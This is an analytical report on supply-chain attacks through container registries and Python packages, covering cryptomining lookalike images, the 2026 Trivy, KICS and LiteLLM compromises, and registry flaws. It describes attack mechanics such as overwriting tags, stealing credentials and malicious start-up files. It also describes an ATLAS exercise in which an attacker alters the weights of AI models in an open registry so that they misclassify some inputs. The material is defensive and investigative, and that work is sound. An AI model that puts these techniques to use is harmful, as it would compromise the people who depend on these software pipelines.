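Other attackers name an image after well-known software instead of relying on typos. Chierici (2023), in *Analysis on Docker Hub Malicious Images*, describes cryptominers that the security company Sysdig found under such names. He thinks people mostly run them after copying commands from blogs and forums. Several accounts had published only one image each, but the images had identical layers, so one attacker was probably behind them. Banning one account does little to stop an attacker who uses several.

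While working for the security company Flare, Morag (2025), in *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub*, found a larger group of 64 images named after software such as Python, MySQL and Nginx, all uploaded in the summer of 2021. The images were crude fakes, all between 313 and 316 MB, although the genuine programs differ greatly in size. In the image named after Gradle, a tool for building software, the Gradle folder contained only one file, a miner, so anyone who needed Gradle would have noticed quickly. A more careful attacker could add malicious code to a working copy of the real image, and the user would see nothing wrong.

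### Descriptions that recommend unsafe settings

The publisher also writes the image's description, so an attacker can copy the genuine project's text. Many descriptions include a command for starting the container, and an attacker can add options to it that run the container in privileged mode or give it access to host directories. The image alone can't set these options.

*Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2020) found recommended start commands in 86,204 repositories. The commands included about 34,000 options that weakened the separation between the container's files and the host's, and about 4,000 that raised the container's privileges. Many of these options have ordinary uses, such as saving a database outside the container. The researchers also uploaded test images whose descriptions recommended dangerous options, and Docker Hub accepted them.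 In their lab, they showed that an image with no malicious software could leak the host's files if the user followed the instructions.

Few users seem to check the images they run. Of 106 people the researchers surveyed, 97% cared only about whether an image worked. Even among the 68 security researchers in the group, 90% ran images exactly as the publisher instructed. The questionnaire spread through the authors' colleagues and classmates, so the percentages may not hold for professional cluster operators.

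### Ten images with AI-themed names

Morag also found ten more recent images that seemed to target machine-learning developers. Their names included "ai-train", "tensor-train-vis" and "predict", their version numbers looked ordinary, and their publishers had plausible account names such as "sandcorp". Together the images had 31,462 pulls but no stars, which Docker Hub users give to images they like.

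When a container started, a script launched a miner and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic is going. The miner produced Monero, a cryptocurrency whose payments are hard to trace. The miner's filename resembled the image's name, so an administrator listing the running processes might have taken the miner for part of the job. Monero mining works well on ordinary processors, so the attackers could profit even from machines without GPUs. A team that monitored only its GPUs could easily have missed the miner.

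Morag traced ten Monero wallets and estimated that they received between $5,200 and $6,300 over about four months, or roughly $43 to $52 a day. His description of the operation as industrial in scale seems exaggerated. If a typical machine earned 50 cents a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 100 machines running constantly would have been enough to earn that much.

The payments are good evidence that the miner ran somewhere, but not that machine-learning developers ran it. Morag infers the intended victims from the names and identifies no one who fell for them. An attacker who had already broken into a cluster might instead choose a name like "ai-train" because it looks normal in a list of training jobs.

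### What a pull count proves

A pull count measures roughly how often a registry has handed out an image, not how many people chose the image, how many machines ran it or who started it. If examplelab launched one job on 64 new nodes, Docker Hub could record 64 pulls for one engineer's decision. With a local cache, it might record only one.

The ten AI-themed images averaged about 3,100 pulls each, which is high for Docker Hub. According to Kapelinski and colleagues, the median repository has 62 pulls, and 95% of repositories have fewer than 1,000. But attackers can raise the count themselves by repeatedly downloading their own image to make it look popular, or by installing it on machines they have already broken into.

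Security researchers have seen attackers try to run their own published images on exposed machines. Remillano's *Malicious Docker Hub Container Images Used for Cryptocurrency Mining* describes an attack on a honeypot, a decoy system left open on purpose. The attacker had uploaded two mining images to Docker Hub and then tried to start them on the decoy. Morag saw another image, "renegadefuel", used against machines whose Docker control interface was open to the internet. In such cases, Docker Hub is just a convenient place to store the malware, and nobody has been tricked into choosing it.

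The same explanation probably covers many of the largest pull counts. In 2021, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 30 mining images with 20 million pulls. TechRadar's *Malicious Docker Hub containers infect 20 million with cryptomining malware* counted those pulls as infections, but Unit 42 had described attackers who use Docker Hub to install miners on compromised clouds. Thirteen of the 30 images had "xmrig", the name of a popular mining program, in their account or image name, which makes it less likely that they were meant to fool people. The estimated earnings were $200,000, or about one cent per pull, so most pulls can't have led to much mining.

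A low pull count isn't reassuring either. In a targeted attack, one download by the right company is enough.

### How common are malicious images?

Surveys of Docker Hub appear to disagree enormously. Liu, Ji and colleagues collected 2,227,244 images and reported 42 malicious ones. Sysdig analyzed more than 250,000 images in 2022 and reported 1,652. Dividing the published totals gives:

42 ÷ 2,227,244 ≈ 0.002%

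1,652 ÷ 250,000 ≈ 0.66%

Sysdig's rate is about 350 times as high, mostly because the earlier figure of one in 53,000 uses the wrong denominator. Liu, Ji and colleagues had checked only 20,147 of the images for malware, and that check found 17 malicious ones, or about 0.08%. They found the other 25 by following up the same repositories and developers. Those 25 are real discoveries, but they don't belong in a rate because the researchers were looking where they expected to find more.

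The corrected rates still differ by a factor of eight, partly because of sampling. Liu, Ji and colleagues took the 10,000 most popular community images, another 10,000 spread across the rest of the popularity ranking, and 147 official images, which Docker curates. None of the official images was malicious. Sysdig left out official images and images from publishers Docker had verified, so it concentrated on the part of Docker Hub where malware is most likely.

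The surveys also define "malicious" differently. Liu, Ji and colleagues examined only the programs that run when a container starts. They required warnings from at least five antivirus companies, then ran each suspect program to confirm. This excludes most false alarms but misses images that download their malware later. Sysdig counted images with embedded passwords and keys as malicious, and these were its second-largest category after miners. An attacker can plant a key as a way back in, but developers also leave keys in images by accident, so some of the 1,652 images were probably careless mistakes rather than attacks.

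Prevasio's *Operation Red Kangaroo* (2020) falls between these two results. The company set out to run all 4 million public images on Docker Hub in isolated test environments and classed 6,432 as "malicious or potentially harmful".

| Survey | Images checked | Images flagged | Rate | What the survey counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ji and colleagues | 20,147 | 17 | 0.08% | Start-up programs confirmed as malware |
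| Prevasio | About 4 million, of which about 11% could not run | 6,432 | 0.16% | Malware, openly labelled miners and hacking tools |
| Chierici (Sysdig) | Over 250,000 | 1,652 | 0.66% | Miners, malicious addresses and embedded secrets |

Prevasio's total included 2,842 miners, most of them advertised as miners, and 1,269 hacking tools, generally labelled as such. Another 1,482 images contained flatmap-stream, a malicious JavaScript package that entered them through another package. It targeted a Bitcoin wallet application, so it would have done nothing in most of those containers. Without the miners and hacking tools, the rate falls to about 0.06%, though that also excludes the miners that attackers disguised.

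According to Kapelinski and colleagues, the 2025 study Dr. Docker crawled about 12.08 million repositories and scanned 33,952 influential images, chosen partly for how many other images build on them. This is a good way to find malware that could spread widely, but it would tend to miss obscure accounts like the ones Morag found. The study also used a corporate antivirus product to identify malware, which makes those results harder for others to reproduce.

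These rates don't give the chance that a given download is malicious, because a small number of repositories receive most downloads. In Kapelinski and colleagues' data, 113 repositories account for 60.6% of all pulls, while the 95% of repositories with fewer than 1,000 pulls together account for less than 0.1%. A team that uses official images and verified publishers, and copies each image's full name from the project's own documentation, avoids most lookalikes but is still exposed if an attacker takes over a real publisher's account.

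### Millions of repositories without images

In 2024, the software company JFrog linked a far larger number of Docker Hub repositories, 2.81 million or about 19% of the total, to spam and malware campaigns. The headline of heise online's report, *2.8 million Docker Hub repositories infected with malware or phishing*, could mislead readers into thinking that a fifth of Docker Hub was dangerous to run.

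Those repositories contained no images, so there was nothing to pull or run. They were text description pages, most with links. About 1.45 million advertised pirated software or game cheats and led to a malicious Windows program. Another 1.07 million offered free e-books and led to pages that asked for credit card details. Some 215,000 held mostly harmless nonsense. Visitors were at risk only if they found a page and clicked a link. Docker (2024) stated that "no malicious container images were discovered by JFrog".

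Docker deleted the repositories and, according to Dark Reading's *Attackers Planted Millions of Imageless Repositories on Docker Hub* (2024), began blocking outside links on the description pages of repositories without images. The episode shows that spammers could create Docker Hub accounts in bulk, but it should not count towards any estimate of poisoned images.

### Genuine images with malicious commands

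Attackers can also mine cryptocurrency on a machine-learning cluster without publishing an image. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) reported attacks on Kubeflow, an open-source platform for running machine-learning jobs on Kubernetes. According to The Hacker News (2021), the attackers started genuine TensorFlow images from the official Docker Hub account and supplied their own commands to mine cryptocurrency.

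Nobody had altered the TensorFlow images, so their digests would have matched the official ones and a check of the publisher would have found nothing wrong. News reports still sometimes group such attacks with malicious images. Operators prevent this kind of attack by keeping control dashboards off the public internet and limiting who can start containers.

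## How does a trusted publisher's image turn malicious?

A correct image name only identifies an account on a registry, and anyone who can push to that account can change which image users download under that name. In 2026, attackers did this on Docker Hub to two security tools, the vulnerability scanner Trivy and the configuration scanner KICS. Researchers also found flaws in registries that would have let an attacker overwrite a publisher's images without stealing a password.

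### How an attacker overwrites a tag

An attacker with a publisher's credential can push a new image under a tag already in use, as in the example of examplelab's tag "2.4". The account name and description stay the same.

The attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to run the image, because build pipelines and clusters pull it automatically. Temporary build machines are especially exposed, since they often start each job with no stored images and have to download a fresh copy.

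An attacker can also publish a malicious image under a new version number, as the KICS attackers did in addition to overwriting existing tags. The new version reaches users who automatically move to the newest release, while an overwritten tag reaches users who chose one version and expected it to stay the same.

Some registries let publishers lock a tag so that nobody can move it. Locking works for version numbers but not for "latest", which has to move with each release. It also doesn't stop an intruder from adding new tags.

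### Trivy, 19 to 23 March 2026

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities in images and code. Teams often run it inside build pipelines, where valuable credentials are accessible. For example, if examplelab scanned each training image with Trivy before pushing it, the scanner might be able to read the credential for "examplelab/train".

The timeline below combines Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) and the Trivy maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

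| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploit a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and steal a privileged token |
| 1 March | The Trivy team discloses the incident and replaces credentials |
| 19 March, about 17:43 | Attackers trigger a malicious release, version 0.69.4, in Trivy's own build pipeline |
| 19 March, 18:22 | The release becomes public, and its image on Docker Hub has the tags "0.69.4" and "latest" |
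| 19 March, about 21:42 | The maintainers' advisory gives this as the end of the first exposure |
| 20 March, 03:26 | According to Docker, attackers point "latest" at malicious content again |
| 22 March, 15:43 | Attackers push images tagged "0.69.5" and "0.69.6" directly to Docker Hub, and also change "latest" |
| 23 March, about 01:40 | The second exposure ends, and "latest" returns to the clean version 0.69.3 |

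In the first wave, Trivy's pipeline built the malicious image and sent it to three registries as if it were an ordinary release. In the second, the attackers used stolen Docker Hub credentials to upload finished images directly, under version numbers 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, which had no matching releases on GitHub. Docker Hub accepted the uploads in both waves because the credentials were valid, which made them, in Docker's words, "indistinguishable from normal Aqua Security activity".

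The altered program started the real scanner and the malicious code side by side, so users still got their scan results. According to Aqua Security, the malicious code copied environment variables, searched the file system for stored credentials and listed the machine's network connections. It then encrypted the data and sent it to a server whose name resembled Aqua's. If the transfer failed, it tried to use a stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account and upload the data there.

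Docker lists the targets as cloud credentials, remote-login keys, Kubernetes tokens, build-pipeline secrets and registry tokens. Registry tokens are probably the most useful to someone who poisons images, because each may let them push images under another publisher's name. Credentials stolen through Trivy also led to the malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026, according to pipebreach's *TeamPCP Part II* (2026).

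The accounts differ on when it was dangerous to pull "latest". The maintainers' advisory lists two periods of exposure, almost three days apart. Docker treats the entire span from the evening of 19 March to the early morning of 23 March as dangerous, because of a change it recorded on 20 March. A team that pulled "latest" on 21 March would therefore be safe according to the advisory but possibly compromised according to Docker, and should check the digest of the image it received. Both accounts agree that version 0.69.3 was clean, and the advisory adds that users who referred to Trivy images by digest were unaffected.

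### Why the Trivy attackers could come back

The March attack began with access left over from February, which Microsoft (2026) and Aqua both attribute to an incomplete clean-up of the earlier incident. According to the maintainers' advisory, the clean-up was incomplete because the team replaced its credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once.

Suppose an attacker has copied two tokens, A and B, and B can read the secrets stored in the build pipeline. The team revokes A and stores a replacement, A2, which the attacker reads using B. When the team revokes B the next day, it has replaced every token on its list, but the attacker can still use A2.

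The advisory describes this only as a possibility, so the reconstruction is plausible but not established. Either way, the team should revoke every credential before issuing replacements, even though automated releases will stop working in between.

The second wave needed a Docker Hub password, which revoking access to GitHub doesn't cancel. The attackers had stolen one separately. Aqua found that they had tried to plant automated jobs in several of its GitHub repositories to steal more credentials, including Docker Hub's, but Aqua hadn't confirmed that this worked. The attackers also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public on the evening of 22 March, so they had regained more than the ability to push images.

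The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools, though anyone could have put the name there.

### Checkmarx KICS, 22 April 2026

KICS, an open-source tool from the security company Checkmarx, checks the configuration files that describe cloud systems and clusters. According to Checkmarx (2026), the Trivy attack gave attackers access to the company's GitHub repositories on 19 March. The company discovered this four days later and began replacing credentials. On 22 April, the attackers used cached credentials to publish a second round of malicious software, including the KICS image.

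Docker confirmed that the intruders logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials. They moved five existing tags and created two new ones:

| Malicious image (shortened digest) | Overwritten tags | New tags |
|---|---|---|
| sha256:2588…230d | v2.1.20, alpine | v2.1.21 |
| sha256:222e…af7b | v2.1.20-debian, debian | v2.1.21-debian |
| sha256:a0d9…51a0 | latest | None |

The supposed new release, v2.1.21, was therefore the same image as v2.1.20. A user who compared the two digests would have had good reason to be suspicious.

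The image tag v2.1.20 existed before the attack and appears in Checkmarx's own list of malicious tags. The company's statement to customers that the malicious artifacts "did not override previously published, known safe versions" is therefore misleading for the image. Users who pulled v2.1.20 by tag during the attack were exposed, but those who pulled the clean image by digest were safe because its digest had not changed.

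The altered KICS program still scanned files normally, but it also encrypted the results and sent them to a server with a Checkmarx-like address, labelling the traffic as KICS telemetry (routine usage data). Socket, the security company that analyzed the image, found that the program could produce an uncensored scan report (The Hacker News, 2026). Configuration files often contain passwords and always reveal something about how a system is built, so the attackers could learn a lot without searching the rest of the machine.

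### The signals that gave KICS away

Docker monitors some repositories for unusual activity, and the new KICS image triggered a review. The reviewers found three mismatches:

- Checkmarx's source repository had no release that matched the new tag.
- The image's provenance record pointed to a different source repository, which someone had created only a day earlier.
- The timing of the push didn't fit the publisher's usual pattern.

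Each of these signs could be innocent. A publisher might push an image before announcing the release, move its source code, or work at an odd hour. Docker acted because all three appeared together. It quarantined the repository, restored the last good image (from 3 March), and notified the small number of users who had pulled a malicious one.

The same checks would have worked better against some of the malicious Trivy images than others. Versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 also had no matching release, so a reviewer could have caught them. Version 0.69.4 would have been harder to catch because it came out of Trivy's own pipeline and had a matching tag in Trivy's repository. Docker learned about the malicious images at about 08:00 on 23 March, more than six hours after Aqua had deleted the last of them.

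On 9 May, after the earlier compromise had been detected, someone published a modified Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins, a widely used build tool. Checkmarx believes the attackers again relied on access from March. In *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, McCarthy (2026) says the root cause was credentials that the company never fully revoked, much as in the Trivy case.

### Half an hour or 83 minutes?

Docker wrote that its review began "within about half an hour" of the KICS push. A later conference talk, WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, describes the malicious code as live for 83 minutes before Docker caught it. Checkmarx's published times explain the difference:

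KICS image on Docker Hub: 12:31:35 to 12:59:46 UTC = 28 minutes 11 seconds

Checkmarx's GitHub Action: 14:17:59 to 15:41:31 UTC = 83 minutes 32 seconds

A GitHub Action is a reusable step in a GitHub build pipeline. The attackers published a malicious version of this one on the same day, 78 minutes after the KICS image went offline. The Action was separate software from the image, and Docker Hub didn't distribute it.

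The mix-up probably started with early reporting. SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) gives the Action's times as the "dangerous Docker Hub window", and the talk may have taken its figure from there or from a similar account. Docker's half hour is the right figure for the image. A team that searched its logs only between 14:17 and 15:41 would have missed any KICS downloads from the attack.

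Later that day, attackers published a malicious version of the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager, and users downloaded it about 334 times. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, Bitwarden's automatic update tool had pulled the poisoned KICS image into its build pipeline. *Checkmarx KICS Docker Hub Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Socket instead blamed a compromised GitHub Action. If Bitwarden's pipeline did pull something malicious between 14:17 and 15:41, the Action is the more likely source, because the image was no longer available from Docker Hub. No one has settled the question publicly, so the case isn't solid proof that one poisoned image led to another compromised product.

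### How much a short exposure helps

Suppose a build pipeline pulls an image by tag at regular intervals of T minutes, starting at a random time, and the malicious image is available for w minutes. The chance that at least one pull gets the malicious image is:

chance = w / T if w is less than T, and 100% otherwise

| Attack | Time available | Pipeline that pulls daily | Pipeline that pulls hourly |
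|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, 19 March | 3 hours 20 minutes | 14% | 100% |
| Trivy, 22–23 March | 9 hours 57 minutes | 41% | 100% |
| KICS, 22 April | 28 minutes | 2% | 47% |

These figures assume that the pipeline runs at random times, that it pulls a tag the attackers changed, and that no local cache supplies an older copy. In practice, many teams run jobs at midnight, and midnight UTC fell within the second Trivy exposure but not the other two. Quick detection protects occasional users well, but a busy pipeline can easily pull a malicious image before anyone notices. Pinning the image by digest protects such a pipeline.

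### CVE-2026-105445: tokens that changed owner on Docker Hub

Publishers can also lose control of their images through a flaw in the registry, even if nobody steals their credentials. Docker Hub's feature for converting a personal account into an organization had such a flaw from 26 August 2024 to 30 September 2026.

People use this feature because Docker Hub can't move a repository from one account to another. Converting the account keeps the old image names working, but the user must name another existing account as the new organization's owner. Lechner (2026), in *Docker Hub Security Advisory*, explains that the conversion also transferred the old account's personal access tokens to that owner. Programs use these tokens instead of a password to log in to the registry.

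Docker Hub changed the owner listed for each token but left its secret value the same, so whoever had created the token could keep using it, and the registry treated them as the new owner. Docker Hub didn't ask the new owner to agree, so an attacker could choose a stranger. The attacker could then use the token to push, pull or delete images in the stranger's repositories and in organizations the stranger could access, within the permission level the attacker had set when creating it.

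The design error was treating a token's owner as an editable label. A token proves only that its user knows a secret, so when the person entitled to access changes, the system has to cancel the old secret and issue a new one. It should also ask the new owner for consent. Docker had promised on its help page since at least August 2024 that the new owner would get an email, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw That Let One User Push Images* (2026), but no such email was sent.

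The access didn't extend to Docker Hub's website, so an attacker couldn't change the victim's password or take over the account. Docker still rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10) because it let an attacker publish images under a legitimate name.

Researchers Peter Molnar and Krisztian Hozak reported the problem on 30 September after reproducing it twice on test accounts with the owners' consent. Docker fixed it in less than four hours. Users didn't have to install anything, and on 2 October Docker emailed those it considered exposed.

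Docker then reviewed every conversion since August 2024 and about 304,000 pushes made with transferred tokens, and found no evidence of exploitation. All the pushes went to repositories that belonged to the converted organization or its named owner. That alone doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker would also have pushed to the named owner's repositories. The stronger evidence is that the same person or team controlled both accounts in the large majority of cases. Where Docker couldn't confirm this, it examined the highest-risk public images and found no malware or tampering.

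The review makes a large campaign of poisoned images unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a small, targeted attack, because Docker described closely examining only the riskiest public images. The logs also record a token only when someone uses it, so an attacker who prepared one but never used it would not appear in them.

### Red Hat Quay: the same risk on a private registry

Many organizations run their own registry instead of relying on Docker Hub, often with Red Hat's Quay software. In November 2026, Red Hat disclosed two critical flaws in Quay. The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw Lets Attackers Read and Overwrite All Private* (2026) describes both.

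The first, CVE-2026-123710, let an attacker add a signing key to the list that Quay trusts. Quay uses these keys to sign the short-lived permits that clients need to push and pull images, so an attacker with a trusted key could sign permits for every repository. The service that manages the keys checked that a request carried a validly signed permit, but it didn't check that Quay had issued that permit for changing keys.

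The attacker needed no account if Quay allowed anonymous access, which it does by default, and otherwise needed only an ordinary one. The flawed logic had been in Quay since its first public version. A key the attacker added keeps working after restarts and password changes, so operators have to install the fixed release and then remove every key they don't recognize. Red Hat advises blocking outside access to the key service until the update is installed.

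The second flaw, CVE-2026-110697, concerned robot accounts, which programs use to push and pull images. When Quay looked up a customer's robot accounts, it treated an underscore in the customer's name as a wildcard that matched any character. A customer called "example_lab" could therefore receive the robot credentials of another called "example-lab". The fix compares the names literally. Quay.io, Red Hat's public service, already has it, but organizations that run their own copy of Quay have to update.

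Moving examplelab's images to a private registry would reduce its dependence on Docker Hub's security but make its own staff responsible for patching. A registry that only internal machines can reach is still exposed if one of those machines runs malicious code.

### Keys that publishers leave in public images

Publishers sometimes accidentally leak credentials, for example by copying a settings file into an image. Deleting the file in a later layer doesn't help, because the earlier layer still contains it and anyone can download that layer separately.

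Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University measured how quickly strangers find such keys (reported in Markovic, 2026, *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*). Over four months, they published 300 copies of the official image for Nginx, a web server, on eight public registries. Each copy contained decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't advertise the images.

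In the study's first round, researchers uploaded 100 images to Docker Hub, each containing an AWS key. Someone used the first key 7.86 seconds after its image went online. The median delay was 51 seconds, and within 15 minutes strangers had used all 100 keys. Across the whole study, more than 140,000 requests were made with the AWS keys, from over 5,000 internet addresses.

The bots are this fast because they don't run the images. They appear to watch Docker Hub's list of new and updated images, read each image's build history and download only the layers likely to contain credentials. The researchers had hidden alarms in the images that would go off if someone started a container, and none went off in the first round. A publisher watching the pull count wouldn't notice in time, because Docker Hub updates it about five to six minutes late.

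The study suggests that a stranger would soon obtain a registry token left in a public image, but its decoys were keys for cloud and AI services, so it doesn't show anyone using a leaked key to poison an image. According to Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, someone with a leaked Docker Hub token and the matching username can read the account's private images and upload malicious ones.

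A leaked key can also go mostly unused for weeks. Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, then mostly left them alone. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests in less than a day, which emptied the account. The researchers suspect thieves resell working keys and the buyers use them later. A month without suspicious activity therefore doesn't show that nobody copied a leaked token, and the publisher should revoke it even after removing the image.

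Limited permissions helped in the experiment's second round, where nobody ran up charges on the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted rights. Similarly, an attacker could not overwrite tags with a registry token that only allows image downloads.

### Private registries that anyone can write to

Some organizations don't require a credential at all. Trend Micro's researchers found exposed registries, about 70% of which had access controls loose enough to allow uploads. ATLAS case study AML.CS0028 covers these registries, and PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack* reproduces the case study's steps.

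The researchers downloaded more than 20,000 images, several terabytes in total, without logging in. The images contained 1,453 different AI models, including systems that recognize faces, identity documents and objects. About half of the models were in the ONNX format.

The case study then describes how an attacker could alter a model's weights and push the changed image under the original name and tag, so that the deployed model would misclassify some inputs. ONNX's limits on code don't prevent someone from changing the weights. The attacker could leave every program in the image untouched, so a search for malicious code would find nothing.

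MITRE classifies the case as an exercise, not an attack. The downloads prove that outsiders could read the models, and they are much better evidence than the later steps. The loose access controls make replacement credible for many of the registries, but the case study doesn't establish how many of them supplied working products. Some may have been abandoned or used only for tests.

The owners could close this gap with ordinary access controls. A registry should require a login and accept uploads only from the build pipeline. examplelab's 64 GPU nodes only need to download images, so their credentials shouldn't permit uploads.

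## How does malicious code enter an image while it is being built?

If examplelab's registry accepts uploads only from the build pipeline, strangers can't push to it, but the pipeline can still build and push a poisoned image. This can happen even if nobody at the lab acts dishonestly or loses a password. Every build starts from someone else's base image, installs other people's packages and runs on a pipeline made largely of outside tools. Malicious code from any of these can end up in an image that has the right name and comes from the right build system.

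### What an image inherits from its base

An image inherits any malicious files in its base's layers. Kapelinski and colleagues use an "exposure score" to estimate how many downloads depend on each image. For an image I, the score is:

E(I) = pulls of I + pulls of every image that I "owns"

Image I owns a later image if the later image contains I's layers and I has more pulls than the later image and all its other ancestors. This rule prevents double counting when one base image builds on another. Alpine's score is about 83 billion pulls, of which 11.8 billion are its own.

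Images built on alpine, ubuntu and debian account for 72% to 86% of those bases' scores. The web server nginx is also very popular, but few people build on it, so nearly all of its score comes from its own pulls.

The ownership rule can understate a base image's importance. If a base has 1,000 pulls and two images built on it have 300 and 5,000, the base scores only 1,300, because the rule credits the 5,000 pulls to the image that received them.

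The score is also a better guide to accidental flaws than to poisoning. Kapelinski and colleagues found one flaw in the compression library zlib in 23,013 scanned images and traced it to at least 1.13 million images built on them. Malicious code would normally spread less widely, because a finished image keeps its old layers when someone overwrites the base's tag. Only images built while the tag points to the poisoned base would inherit the code. The 83 billion pulls also accumulated over years, so they don't predict how many people a poisoned alpine would harm, but they do show which publishers most need strong protection.

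### The xz backdoor in old Debian images

The xz backdoor of 2024 reached images through honest publishers. Debian, Fedora and openSUSE had all distributed the malicious version of xz before anyone discovered it in late March. *Persistent Risk* (2025), a report by the software-security company Binarly, found 12 Debian images on Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor more than a year later. Ten had tags dated 11 March 2024 and came from Debian's development branches, not its stable release. The other two had no tag.

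Binarly then found 23 more images that other people had built on those 12, for a total of 35. Eight contained OpenCV, a computer-vision library, and one was for running GitHub build jobs. Four were the newest versions in their repositories, so a user who looked for the latest release would have chosen a backdoored image.

The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has no way to look up which images use a given base, so Binarly compiled its list of repositories by hand and through web searches. It examined only Debian and did not trace beyond images built directly on the original 12. A map of shared layers like the one Kapelinski and colleagues built would make such a search much easier, although theirs covers mainly recent tags and could miss images from 2024.

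Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 images, and Debian declined. According to Anvilogic, a security company, the maintainers wanted to preserve the images as an archive and considered the risk low. The backdoor works only if the container runs an SSH (remote-login) server that the attacker can reach over the network and the attacker has the matching private key.

Debian is probably right about the risk. Most training containers don't run an SSH server, although some multi-node jobs start one so that the machines can launch processes on each other. The archival argument is weaker, since Debian could keep the files somewhere an ordinary image pull doesn't reach. But deleting the 12 images wouldn't have cleaned up the other 23, which include the same layers. Their owners would have to rebuild them on a clean base.

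### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

Malicious packages can spread faster than malicious base images, because many builds install the newest version automatically. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM's Python package began in the project's own build pipeline, which automatically ran the latest version of the Trivy scanner, which had been poisoned. According to Dholakia and Jaff (2026) in *Security Townhall Updates*, this was so damaging because all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, where LiteLLM's publishing passwords were stored as environment variables. The scanner could therefore read all of those passwords, although it didn't need any of them.

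The attackers used a stolen token to upload two releases directly to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway software. The code would run only when a program loaded that file.

Version 1.82.8 soon followed and added a Python start-up file, `litellm_init.pth`. The malicious code now ran in every Python process that used the same package directory, even a training script that imported only PyTorch.

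The malware collected environment variables, remote-login keys, database passwords, and cloud and Kubernetes credentials, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters.

Many affected teams may not have known they used LiteLLM, because installing another package could bring it in even if it wasn't in the build file. The security company Integrity360 lists several AI packages that depend on LiteLLM, including MLflow, which many teams use to record training experiments.

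### How long the malicious packages were available

LiteLLM's maintainers say PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, which blocked further installation. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes.

PyPI's figure is more credible. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and it received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before anyone had complained. The download count also fits the longer period better. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, while LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads per minute:

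119,000 ÷ 40 minutes ≈ 2,975 per minute, or 175% of the normal rate

119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 per minute, or 46% of the normal rate

The first result would require far more downloads than usual, even if every user had taken the newest version. PyPI concludes from the second that about 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version. The estimate is rough because it compares one Tuesday with a weekly average, but it suggests that open version ranges are very common.

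If PyPI measured the time to quarantine from 10:39, the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC. But LiteLLM tells users to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect, by which time the packages had been deleted. A lab searching its build logs should use the later time, since checking a few more hours takes little effort.

### Two images built at 11:10

In a hypothetical example, examplelab built two images at 11:10 UTC that morning with the same base and training script but different version rules for LiteLLM.

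| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the package list | `litellm>=1.80` | `litellm==1.82.6` |
| Version installed | 1.82.8 | 1.82.6 |
| Malicious start-up file in the image | Yes | No |

PyPI's report says the malware ran on installation, but the location of the code suggests that it usually ran slightly later. Installing a ready-built Python package only copies its files, and the `.pth` file takes effect the next time Python starts. No later command in examplelab's build file starts Python, so the code in image A would first run on the GPU nodes, in all 576 launcher and worker processes. If the build had ended with a short Python test, the code would also have run on the build machine and could have stolen any credentials there.

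Deleting the packages from PyPI doesn't change image A. The lab's registry still has it, and a job that pulls it a week later runs the same malware. Even rebuilding the image may not remove the malware, because build tools cache finished layers and reuse them if the command and its inputs haven't changed. The lab has to delete the cached layer or turn off the cache for the rebuild. The same cache could have protected image A if the build machine had still held a clean layer from the day before.

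Image B is safe from this attack, but specifying an exact version of one package doesn't control the versions of the others. If the list had specified an exact version of MLflow and left out LiteLLM, the installer would have chosen a recent LiteLLM release that MLflow accepted. PyPI therefore recommends a lock file, which lists every package, including indirect dependencies, with its exact version and a hash of the file. The command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output can't be used to detect whether a package server has supplied a different file under the same version number.

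A lock file can also pin a compromised package. If an engineer had created one at 11:10, it would have recorded the malicious version 1.82.8 and its correct hash. Later builds would have failed once PyPI deleted the file, unless the lab's own package mirror had kept a copy.

### Why LiteLLM's own image stayed clean

The malicious March releases of LiteLLM on PyPI could not enter the project's official proxy image, because the image's build pinned dependencies to exact versions and didn't install LiteLLM from the compromised packages.

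Specifying exact versions in the build was good practice, but it doesn't fully explain the outcome. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the exposed environment also held credentials for publishing container images. An attacker with those credentials could have overwritten the image's tags directly, whatever versions the build specified. LiteLLM compared its recent releases with their source code and found no sign of tampering.

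LiteLLM then began to split its pipeline into four isolated environments, two for different kinds of tests, one for security scans and one for publishing. With this separation, a poisoned scanner can't read the publishing credentials. The project also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives an approved pipeline a short-lived token for each release instead of a permanent one. This makes a stolen token much less useful, although malicious code in the publishing step can still use it before it expires.

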